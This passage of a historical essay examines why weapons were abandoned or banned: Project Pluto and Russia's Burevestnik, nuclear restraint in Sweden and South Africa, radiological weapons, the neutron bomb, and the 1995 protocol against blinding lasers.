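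The department was studying a programme of flight tests that would have cost between $200 million and $500 million. The magazine pointed out that if the tests succeeded, officials would find it hard to explain why they were not ordering the weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force cancelled Pluto, which had cost $260 million, on 1 July 1964, the date on the magazine's article.

### Which reasons decided it

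The best explanation for the decision is that ballistic missiles already did SLAM's job, which left no military requirement for it. By 1964 the United States had ICBMs in silos and Polaris missiles on submarines, and McNamara expected them to stay safe from Soviet attack for a long time. An ICBM arrives in about half an hour, while SLAM would have needed nearly two hours to fly 8,000 kilometres and could not have entered service before 1970. Both sides in the quarrel treated the missing requirement as the central issue.

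The project's supporters replied that a Soviet defence able to stop one kind of ballistic missile might stop them all, whereas SLAM would approach low and from any direction. The magazine estimated that 100 nuclear ramjet missiles would cost less than $1 billion and match the striking power of 60 Polaris submarines, but these were a supporter's figures for a missile nobody had flown. McNamara's judgement held up, because neither side built a defence that could stop a large ballistic missile attack, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited such defences.

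Cost mattered mainly because the Defense Department did not want the missile. The sum in dispute that June was $5.5 million, in a year when the United States spent about $50 billion on defence. But a flight programme would have cost at least three-quarters as much again as the whole project had so far, which was hard to justify without a military requirement.

Flight testing was also dangerous. Parsch explains that the only practical route was over the Pacific, where the missile would end up in the ocean as tons of radioactive wreckage, and that nobody had a satisfactory plan for a missile that went out of control. The 1964 article gives the price of flight tests but doesn't mention this danger, which its writer had reason to leave out. The danger probably made officials less willing to pay for flight tests, but it did not stop one, because the government had never approved any.

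Possible harm to allies made ICBMs look even better than SLAM, because ICBMs pass over allied countries without harming them. SLAM would have made a destructive sonic boom along its route, and its exhaust would have carried radioactive particles from the fuel. The Nevada fact sheet lists danger to allies among the Pentagon's worries. Merkle's side replied that the particles would spread too thinly to harm anyone, but this did not address the boom.

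CSIS attributes the cancellation solely to unresolved environmental and safety concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the 1964 record. Hecla and Kemp's explanation, that Congress saw no well-defined military purpose, fits that record better, although the Joint Committee had pressed for a flight test.

The claim that Washington feared provoking the Soviet Union seems to be a later embellishment. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* gives it as one of three reasons, saying that policymakers worried about forcing the Soviet Union to build its own unstoppable missile. The magazine's writer counted the trouble SLAM would cause Soviet defence planners as a point in its favour, and described no official who disagreed. The Chapman account is unreliable on other points too. It says the project ended abruptly, two weeks after the full-power test, but the gap was about six weeks, and two committees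 had publicly threatened the project's budget. A document from McNamara's office could still show that the fear existed, but the decision can be explained without that fear.

Pluto is therefore a case of a state declining a weapon because it had a substitute. The reasons recorded in 1964 did not include a belief that owning such a weapon would be wrong.

### Russia's Burevestnik

On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, or storm petrel. NATO calls it Skyfall, and Russian media date the programme to 2001. The programme was going badly when Putin announced it. American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests by 2019, with only two partial successes, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

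On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed five specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, on a barge near the Nyonoksa test site on the White Sea, just after they had raised a reactor from the seabed. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. According to RFE/RL's *An Arctic Test Of A 'Flying Nuclear Reactor'*, American officials concluded that a nuclear reaction during the recovery had caused the explosion. *A Possible Design for Burevestnik* (2026), an article on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, suggests that the reactor's controls slid into position and started the reaction. Hecla and Kemp report that Russia's weather service detected short-lived products of nuclear fission and later deleted its statement.

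Russia moved the tests to Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago. In *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (2021), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis describes satellite radar images that showed preparations there on 16 August 2021. Putin claimed a successful final test in October 2023, but the tests continued. In 2024 the analyst Decker Eveleth found a probable launch site beside a nuclear warhead store at Vologda, nearly 500 kilometres north of Moscow.

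The most important claim so far is that a Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, reported this to Putin, according to Liang and Karamitsu (2025), *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*. The average speed would be about 930 kilometres an hour, similar to an airliner's. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed a launch from Novaya Zemlya, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic*. Norwegian officials also said the missile had flown much longer than in earlier tests, but gave no distance. The Russian defence ministry released no footage.

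In May 2026 Putin said that development was in its final stages. In late August two aircraft that track test missiles, a radar plane and a group of ships were in their usual positions around Novaya Zemlya, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026). Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that the ships' first trip out was probably a rehearsal. On 25 September Russian state television's website still described the next tests as in preparation.

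### What outsiders know about the engine

Hecla and Kemp, two researchers at MIT, think it almost impossible that Russia revived the Pluto ramjet, although many analysts first assumed it had. They measured the missile in Russian publicity videos by comparing it with objects of known size, such as a fire extinguisher. Its long, narrow wings suit flight below the speed of sound. They also tracked puffs of rocket exhaust from frame to frame and estimated a speed of Mach 0.79.

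A ramjet works badly at that speed. By their calculation, it would need a reactor of more than 50 megawatts, packed at least three times as densely as any known air-cooled reactor. A turbojet, which compresses air with spinning blades, would need only about 4 megawatts to cruise. They think air most likely flows straight through the reactor core, as it did in Pluto.

| | SLAM | Burevestnik (estimates) |
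|---|---|---|
| Length | 27 m | 9.5 m |
| Weight | 27.5 tonnes | about 3.3 tonnes |
| Speed | Mach 3.5 at low level | about Mach 0.8 |
| Engine | ramjet | probably a turbojet |
| Reactor power | 460 to 513 MW in ground tests | about 4 MW at cruise |
| Warheads | 14 to 26 | probably one |

Russia has not disclosed the engine's design or fuel, or released a photograph of it. Hecla and Kemp cannot rule out a sealed system, in which a separate coolant carries heat from the reactor to the air. Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* explains that a sealed system would avoid most of the radioactive exhaust but would be heavier and have more parts that could fail. The videos also show rockets strapped to the missile. These may be part of the normal launch, or may have substituted for the reactor during early trials.

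It is also uncertain how long the reactor powered the October flight. NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) notes that the flight would be the first by any aircraft on nuclear power, if the analysis is right. American and Soviet aircraft carried working reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, but flew on ordinary engines. Lawyers, Guns & Money calls the turbojet plausible but says that settling the matter would take photographs and more details of the tests.

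Monitoring stations in Norway measured no radiation after the flight, but this is only weak evidence against a reactor. Hecla and Kemp calculate that neutrons escaping from such a reactor would make at least 5 trillion becquerels of radioactive gas for each megawatt-hour (a becquerel is one atomic decay a second), or more than 300 trillion over fifteen hours at 4.3 megawatts. Nearly all of it would be argon-41, half of which decays in less than two hours, so about one part in 10,000 would remain after a day. Wind could also carry the gas away from the stations.

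### Why Russia wants what the United States dropped

Putin says Russia developed its nuclear-powered missile in response to American missile defence. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and it has since built defences against ballistic missiles. In 2025 it announced a larger system, Golden Dome. Russian planners fear that an American first strike could destroy most of their missiles and that the shield could then stop the few that survived, according to Associated Press' *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026). Pluto's supporters made a similar case in 1964, with the countries reversed. McNamara could dismiss it because he trusted American ICBMs to get through. If Russian planners trust theirs less, a missile that avoids the defences is more useful to them.

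There are good reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. CSIS quotes Putin saying in 2001 that the American withdrawal did not threaten Russia, which had long had an effective way to overcome missile defences. Russia has enough missiles to overwhelm any shield the United States is likely to build soon. The Burevestnik also lacks SLAM's main protection, its speed. Defenders have shot down many slow cruise missiles in Ukraine and the Middle East, and satellites may be able to see the Burevestnik's rocket launch. Its advantage is that it can take a long route and approach from a side the defender isn't watching. Hecla and Kemp regard it as a hedge against future defences that adds little to what Russia can already do.

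They also describe it as a prestige weapon, built partly to frighten. The timing of the 2025 announcement supports this. The United States had just been considering whether to send Tomahawk cruise missiles to Ukraine, and Putin was offering to observe the limits of the last Russian-American nuclear treaty for a year after it expired in February 2026. CSIS thinks the test was meant to influence both decisions. The Insider's *Russia adopting the Burevestnik after just one test is a publicity stunt* reports an expert's view that the missile is still unreliable.

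The interests of Russia's nuclear industry may matter too. The podcast episode *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses whether bureaucratic politics is driving the project. The weapons institute at Sarov designed the engine, and Sergei Kiriyenko, who headed Rosatom until 2016, now holds a senior post in the Kremlin. In August 2025 he and Gerasimov met Putin at Sarov. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, told RFE/RL that the visit would have let the engineers show that they had done what Putin asked. This is suggestive, but without Russian records nobody can tell whether the institute pushed the missile on the Kremlin or the Kremlin ordered it.

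One of Putin's orders suggests that prestige and institutional interests drove the Burevestnik more than military need did. After the October 2025 flight, seven years after he had announced the weapon, he told the armed forces to work out what class of weapon it was and how they might use it. The House Appropriations Committee stopped Pluto because the military had not stated a use for it. Russia's legislature had no such control over the Burevestnik, and the programme continued after a dozen failed tests and the deaths at Nyonoksa.

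The Russian programme also helps separate the reasons Pluto was cancelled. A government willing to risk contaminating its own Arctic territory could flight-test a reactor, although the Burevestnik's is about a hundred times less powerful than Pluto's. The United States kept to its decision because the substitute continued to work, but that decision did not bind a state that had different fears or wanted the weapon partly for show.

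The idea could spread further. Hecla and Kemp note that most recent research on nuclear-powered unmanned aircraft comes from China, though all the papers published since 2018 are computer studies. Nikolaev (2026) reported for Russian state television that a commentator in the *Washington Examiner* had called for an American equivalent of the Burevestnik. The objection that ended Pluto also applies to that proposal, because American submarines, ICBMs and bombers can already reach the same targets.

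## Nuclear arms, radiological weapons and the neutron bomb

The United States could give up its nuclear ramjet because it had other nuclear weapons. Most states have gone without nuclear weapons, although governments have valued them more than any other weapon as protection against invasion. Many never had the money or engineers to build them. But about 21 countries looked into building a bomb and never got one, and a few could have built one within years.

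### Counting the states that stopped

The most useful count is in the political scientist Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), which found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published the paper, says 17 countries launched a programme, while another summary of the paper says 16. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) uses his data with the following rules.

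| Stage | What counts | Countries that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Considering | Leaders explore whether to get the weapons, or expand the country's nuclear capability, without a dedicated programme | 31 |
| Pursuing | An active programme to get the weapons, or the ability to build them at short notice | 16 or 17 |
| Possessing | A nuclear explosive device that the country can deliver | 10 |

The ten are today's nine nuclear powers and South Africa. The rules leave out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their territory after 1991 but never had operational control of them.

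Not all of the other 21 countries declined the bomb. Germany lost the Second World War before its programme got far, and UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War. Argentina may never have wanted a weapon. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date its programme from 1968 to 1990 but find no enemy it needed a bomb to deter. They think it wanted independence in energy and technology. Argentina refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspections. It began enriching uranium in secret only after the United States cut off fuel supplies to countries outside the treaty.

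### Sweden

Within weeks of the atomic bombings of Japan, Sweden's military leaders asked the defence research agency how the country might use the new technology. Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance, and its officers wanted nuclear weapons mainly to stop an invasion. The agency planned for 100 weapons. The government designed its civilian nuclear programme so that it could also supply a military one. According to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010), by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years.

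The public debate began in 1954, when Sweden's commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives agreed with him, but the governing Social Democrats were divided. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) credits much of the outcome to the prime minister, Tage Erlander, who had studied physics and at first favoured the bomb. In February 1956 Erlander persuaded his party's board to postpone the decision. He argued that Sweden still knew too little about how to make the weapons, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers. Two women on the board, Inga Thorsson and Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest.

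Delay suited both sides because opponents could campaign while supporters continued the technical work. In 1958 parliament paid only for research into protecting Sweden from nuclear attack, but the agency used this research as cover for studying weapons and their cost. Labour unions, churches and peace groups joined Thorsson's campaign. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965 only 17 per cent wanted it and 69 per cent opposed it.

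The armed forces also lost interest. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds.

The United States worked against a Swedish bomb by selling Sweden missiles, which made Swedish forces dependent on the United States. It also cut the price of reactor fuel and required buyers not to use the fuel for weapons, which made the dual-purpose reactors expensive by comparison.

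The most disputed part of the story is whether the United States promised to protect Sweden. Wennstrom writes in The Spectator that it promised a nuclear guarantee. A secret American policy paper of 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. He thinks that Swedish commanders sensed the change in policy and assumed that American nuclear weapons protected them. That belief made it easier for them, and for the Conservatives, to give up the plans.

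By 1961 Erlander had told his foreign minister that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. Sweden became a leading voice for disarmament and signed the NPT on 19 August 1968. The treaty formalized a decision against the bomb that Erlander, most voters and much of the military had already made.

### South Africa

South Africa began studying nuclear explosions for mining in 1969. Accounts collected in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington 1999) date the turn to weapons anywhere from 1973 to 1978. During those years the white minority government came to feel surrounded. Portugal left Angola and Mozambique, and Cuban troops arrived in Angola with Soviet support. The United States secretly backed South Africa's intervention in Angola but withdrew its support when the operation became public. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on foreign pressure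 against the programme, South Africa sought the bomb as insurance because it had no protector.

South Africa's leaders did not plan to use the bomb in battle. They planned to neither confirm nor deny having it unless someone threatened the country's territory. They would then tell the United States in private, hoping it would step in, and if that failed, announce the weapon or test one.

In August 1977 Soviet satellites spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Moscow told Washington. President Jimmy Carter's ambassador threatened South Africa with serious consequences. Carter wrote on a memorandum that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they had to: "Let them save face". South Africa called off the test and promised not to develop nuclear explosives, but it kept developing them in secret. It had its first deliverable weapon in 1982 and six by the end of the decade.

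Sanctions hurt South Africa's economy but did not stop its nuclear weapons programme. Foreign governments demanded that the country both join the NPT and end apartheid, and a 1986 American law combined the two demands. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue if they gave up the bomb but kept apartheid. In September 1985, as foreign creditors were calling in loans, ministers reviewed the programme and kept the plan for seven weapons.

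The situation changed in December 1988, when Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola and South Africa accepted independence for Namibia. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, found a September 1988 paper in which the foreign ministry argued that the bomb had no sensible target in Africa. It had not deterred attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and the ministry warned that revealing it might provoke the great powers to strike first. The state arms company still wanted to continue, but by 1989 it saw better prospects in other projects.

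F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and told ministers that he would end apartheid and dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. The cabinet approved the plan in November. Technicians took the bombs apart one at a time, so the government kept some until the end of the process. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions the same day. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993.

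Historians disagree about whether the government also wanted to keep the bomb from a future ANC government. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) does not mention this motive and says de Klerk had always doubted the weapons' usefulness. Waldo Stumpf, who helped run the dismantling, also denied that de Klerk feared the ANC would misuse them. But the head of national intelligence later said he had worried about it, and a record from November 1989 shows the atomic energy corporation urging quick accession to the NPT because the ANC might take power. That record is stronger evidence than the later recollections, although it shows only one agency's view, not de Klerk's motives.

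Long and Grillot (2000) argue that security alone cannot explain South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons, because a state in its position should have kept its deterrent. But the threat that had justified the weapons was disappearing, and keeping them made it harder to end the country's isolation. De Klerk's beliefs help to explain why he acted within weeks of taking office, whereas his predecessor had continued the programme through years of sanctions.

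### Guarantees, cost, politics and the treaty

Studies of many countries suggest that security guarantees discourage proliferation. Bleek and Lorber (2014), cited by Gartzke and Kroenig, found that states with guarantees have less incentive to build their own weapons. But Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO. South Korea, an American ally, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s when the United States was withdrawing troops, and stopped after Washington threatened the alliance. A guarantee works only if the protected state believes it, and it works partly because the protector can threaten to withdraw it.

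Cost explains less about why states gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa's programme had a yearly budget of about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and at most 25 million at the end of the decade, and it employed about 400 people at its height. Cost did matter in Sweden, because each military service could see what it would lose to pay for the bomb.

Domestic politics mattered in both countries. Sweden's long public debate gave opponents time to organise. In South Africa only a handful of ministers knew about the secret programme, so a new president could end it without persuading the public. But democracy does not guarantee restraint, since the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all built nuclear weapons.

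The NPT came after the main decision in both cases. Its supporters can reply that it let de Klerk prove the weapons were gone, and that it assures states their neighbours are not building bombs. The treaty also encourages the sharing of civilian nuclear technology, which may work against its purpose. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a finding by Brown and Kaplow that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, makes proliferation more likely. Members can also leave on three months' notice if they judge their supreme interests to be at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

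### The pressures of 2025 and 2026

Several events have weakened the reasons for restraint. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising in 1994 to respect its borders in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Many Ukrainians now regard that bargain as a mistake, although Ukraine could not have fired the weapons without first gaining control of them. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader eight years later. North Korea cites Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

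In 2025 European allies began to doubt American protection. In March President Emmanuel Macron of France offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to other European countries, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. In South Korea about three-quarters of the public wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, which gave it the formal guarantee of protection it had lacked in the 1960s. Wennstrom notes that Sweden could still leave the NPT.

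Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Governments could conclude that starting a nuclear programme may invite an attack, or that having the bomb deters one, since North Korea has it and has not been attacked. The lapse of the last Russian-American nuclear treaty also makes it harder to persuade other states that the great powers are keeping their NPT promise to work towards disarmament.

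Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* lists nine nuclear powers, and despite the talk of new arsenals, no country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006. Macron's and Tusk's proposals also concern shared protection among allies, the kind of arrangement that helped Sweden stop pursuing nuclear weapons.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, traces the idea in fiction to a 1941 story by Robert Heinlein. That same year, scientists advising the American government listed radioactive dust among the possible military uses of atomic energy. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the United States prepared detectors in case Germany used radioactive dust. In 1951, Congressman Albert Gore Sr. suggested to President Truman that the army contaminate a strip of land across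 Korea to keep enemy troops out.

Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter reconstructed the history of the American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes in a 2020 article in International Security. According to a summary by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020), several countries pursued these weapons and three tested them repeatedly, but none of the three deployed them. Iraq tested one in 1987 and was disappointed with the results. The American and Soviet programmes developed alongside nuclear and chemical weapons work and ended by the late 1950s.

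Supporters of radiological weapons thought they could close off ground or empty a city, and some called them humane because people could leave before the radiation harmed them. Field tests, which the United States began in Utah in 1949, made the practical problems clear. The material lost strength in storage, so an army could not simply stockpile it. It endangered the crews who handled it and was hard to spread evenly over a useful area. Radiation also acts too slowly to stop soldiers who are willing to cross contaminated ground. Making enough material would have used reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium for bombs.

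Atomic bombs were meanwhile becoming plentiful, and they did more damage immediately. The best explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union stopped work on radiological weapons is therefore that the weapons had little military use and atomic bombs could replace them. No treaty required either country to stop. They agreed on a draft ban only in 1979, and negotiators in Geneva never completed it. The Luxembourg Forum's *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons* nevertheless calls the outcome "by no means preordained", because a combination of causes produced it. A more powerful sponsor inside either government might have kept the work going longer.

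Interest in radiological weapons persists. In 2015 Russian television showed a plan for a nuclear-powered torpedo intended to contaminate an enemy's coast, and in October 2025 President Putin announced a successful test of the weapon, called Poseidon. It would carry a nuclear warhead, so it is not a purely radiological weapon. Potter and colleagues warn that the war in Ukraine could encourage other states to pursue radiological weapons.

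### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that kills more by radiation and less by blast than an ordinary one. The United States wanted it for West Germany, where NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks broke through. Advocates said it would kill tank crews while sparing more of the surrounding towns, making the threat to use it more credible to the Soviet Union. Opponents feared that commanders might use a less destructive weapon more readily.

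The Washington Post revealed the plan in June 1977. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the weapon a perversion of thinking, and more than a million people signed a Dutch petition against it. Soviet propaganda encouraged the campaign. In March 1978 the Dutch defence minister resigned because his government would not reject the weapon outright.

The protest alone did not stop the weapon. The American military and Carter's main foreign policy advisers wanted it, but Carter would order production only if the Europeans promised to accept it. West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt wanted the Americans to decide on production themselves and insisted that at least one other country on the continent take the weapon too. Each leader wanted another to accept the political damage. By March diplomats had worked out a compromise in which the United States would build the weapon and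 offer to give it up in arms talks, and the allies would accept it if the talks failed.

Carter cancelled the NATO meeting that was to approve the compromise. On 7 April 1978 he deferred production but ordered new warheads that engineers could later convert into neutron weapons. Schmidt, who had taken political risks to support the plan, was furious. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled that Carter did not want to be remembered for a bomb that killed people and left buildings standing. This is evidence of a norm, because Carter was considering how others would judge the weapon.

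The decision lasted three years, until President Ronald Reagan ordered full production in August 1981. He kept the weapons in the United States, which he could do without asking the allies, who were already facing huge protests over new American missiles. The United States built about 700 neutron warheads and shells for short-range missiles and artillery. In a crisis it would have had to fly them to Europe, and their arrival might have alarmed the Soviet Union and divided NATO.

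Military doubts about the neutron bomb had more influence later. Critics pointed out that many irradiated soldiers would live long enough to keep fighting, and that any nuclear weapon, however small, could start a larger nuclear war. During the 1980s NATO put more effort into accurate conventional anti-tank weapons. France and China also tested neutron weapons, but neither is known to have deployed them.

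The end of the Cold War removed the weapon's purpose. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and technicians had dismantled the last neutron shells by 2003. Public protest had made the weapon politically difficult for European governments, and their quarrel with Carter over who should take responsibility had delayed the weapon, but the American army gave it up for good only when Soviet tanks were leaving Germany.

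## Blinding lasers, 1986 to 2026

Public protest delayed the neutron bomb, but the United States eventually built it. In 1995 a much smaller campaign, run mainly by lawyers and doctors, helped stop an American laser weapon five weeks after the army placed its first production order. That October, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now cite the ban as a model.

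### How a laser blinds

The eye focuses a laser beam as it would focus a distant star. In the dark, the pupil is about 7 millimetres wide, and the eye can concentrate the beam into a spot about 0.02 millimetres wide on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. The light becomes more intense in proportion to the change in area:

(7 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 120,000

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) gives a similar figure, 100,000 times or more, for how much the eye concentrates laser light on the retina. A low-energy laser that would barely warm a soldier's skin at a distance can therefore burn his retina. A very short pulse also produces a shock wave that bursts blood vessels. The blood can spread across the eye, so even a burn at the edge of the retina may end useful sight. Doctors in 1995 had no effective treatment.

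Only visible and near-infrared light, with wavelengths from about 400 to 1,400 nanometres, reaches the retina. Victims may not see the beam before it injures them, because the infrared part of this range is invisible.

Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse. A lens 50 millimetres wide gathers about fifty times as much light as the pupil and directs it into the eye. Gunners, missile crews and artillery observers use such instruments, and an enemy particularly wants to stop them. Pilots are also good targets, since even a few seconds of lost vision can make them abandon an attack.

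Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that US Army studies in the early 1980s called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers". A laser could overload an electronic night sight, and the crew might then switch to ordinary sights, which would expose their eyes to the beam.

Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later to guide bombs and missiles. Most of these lasers worked at wavelengths that reach the retina, and the US military had recorded 23 major eye accidents by 1984. Goggles could block a known wavelength but not a weapon that changed wavelengths. A ban was hard to write because a soldier could blind someone with either a rangefinder or a laser weapon.

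### The weapons of 1995

American companies began work on laser weapons for army helicopters in the mid-1970s. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons by 1995 without fully fielding one. The army cancelled a laser for tanks and helicopters in 1983 because it was too heavy. It sent prototypes of two later weapons, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the hand-held Dazer, to the Gulf War of 1991, but troops did not use them. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that commanders worried about the dangers and the lack of any policy. When marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, their commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle anyone.

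The American weapon closest to service was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), fired from an M16 rifle and powered from a backpack. An army legal review said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres. On 31 August 1995 the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 weapons and 25 training sets. It planned to buy about 2,500 weapons at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

That spring the Chinese state company Norinco had shown a similar weapon, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. It stood on a tripod and weighed 33 kilograms. Norinco wrote in its sales leaflet that the weapon could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The company claimed a range of two to three kilometres against the naked eye, up to five against someone using a sight with sevenfold magnification, and ten for temporary blinding.

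Some forces had already pointed lasers at people. Britain fitted warships with the Laser Dazzle Sight in the early 1980s and reportedly used it against attacking pilots in the Falklands War. Soviet ships shone lasers at Western aircraft. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent harmful uses of lasers against each other's forces in peacetime, but Americans reported four more incidents that autumn, one of which injured a crew member's eyes. American military intelligence also thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war. The 1995 ban was pre-emptive in that no army depended on blinding lasers, although lasers had probably injured people in war.

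### From indifference to a treaty

Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who helped lead the later campaign, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. A few states that wanted the weapons blocked the proposed wording, and the conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987.

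The ICRC then held four meetings of experts. In June 1989 specialists in lasers, medicine and law considered whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons. The second meeting, in mid-1990, studied how battlefield lasers injure the eye. That November doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

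A US Army legal memorandum concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier did not cause "unnecessary suffering", the legal test that dates from the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Drollette (2014) describes a similar defence of US Air Force research, the argument that permanent blindness was no worse than what napalm or bombs did to people. The ICRC's supporters replied that rifles and other ordinary weapons kill only about a quarter of the soldiers they hit, and that half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days. Human Rights Watch added that armies would probably shoot at soldiers they had just blinded, so the laser would not replace lethal fire.

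At the fourth meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but most favoured a new protocol to the CCW.

In February 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW. Most governments wanted it to concentrate on land mines, but it also gave opponents of blinding lasers a chance to seek a ban. Sweden pressed until the preparatory documents mentioned possible "future Protocols". In August 1994 the ICRC proposed a ban on blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban on a particular type of weapon. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one.

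Campaigners had no victims of blinding lasers to show the public. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover. Inter Press Service repeated the comparison in its coverage of the 1995 conference, describing lines of blinded men walking hand in hand from the trenches. The comparison was medically inexact, because most soldiers blinded by gas recovered their sight within weeks, while a laser burn is permanent. But it linked an unfamiliar device to a weapon that governments had already renounced. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the American Blinded Veterans Association joined the campaign.

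In a May 1995 report, Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to Congress, and warned that the army was about to order the LCMS. According to Doswald-Beck, the news about the LCMS and the ZM-87 helped the campaign by convincing officials that the weapons were real. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July, asking him to forbid deliberate blinding.

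On 1 September, the day after the army signed the LCMS contract, Perry announced that the Pentagon "prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness". The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. China had not said whether it would support a ban, but its delegate agreed to negotiate. On 5 October the delegates settled the text, and the deputy defence secretary, John White, ordered the army to end the LCMS programme. The conference's talks on mines had broken down, but it adopted Protocol IV to the CCW on 13 October 1995.

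### What Protocol IV forbids and what it leaves open

Article 1 bans the use of lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions ...", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

The phrase about combat functions closed a loophole. Delegates had disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state escape the ban by giving its laser a second purpose. The American delegation said the word also covered weapons with several functions, and the ICRC persuaded the conference to write this into the text.

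The ban does not cover dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily, but a laser strong enough to dazzle at long range may blind at short range. In 1995, several experts doubted that anyone could build a weapon that only dazzled, especially in daylight, when the eye is less sensitive. When the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes but seemed to be turning others into dazzlers, including a version of the LCMS.

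Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Delegates added the words about optical equipment in private talks on the evening of 3 October, apparently to win over governments that objected to another article. A laser can disable a camera without reaching anyone's eyes, but a beam aimed at binoculars leaves them undamaged and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that aiming at binoculars is therefore deliberate blinding, which the exemption cannot cover. Arkin reads the text as banning only attacks on the naked eye. On his reading, the protocol would have allowed the LCMS, which the army described as a weapon against optics.

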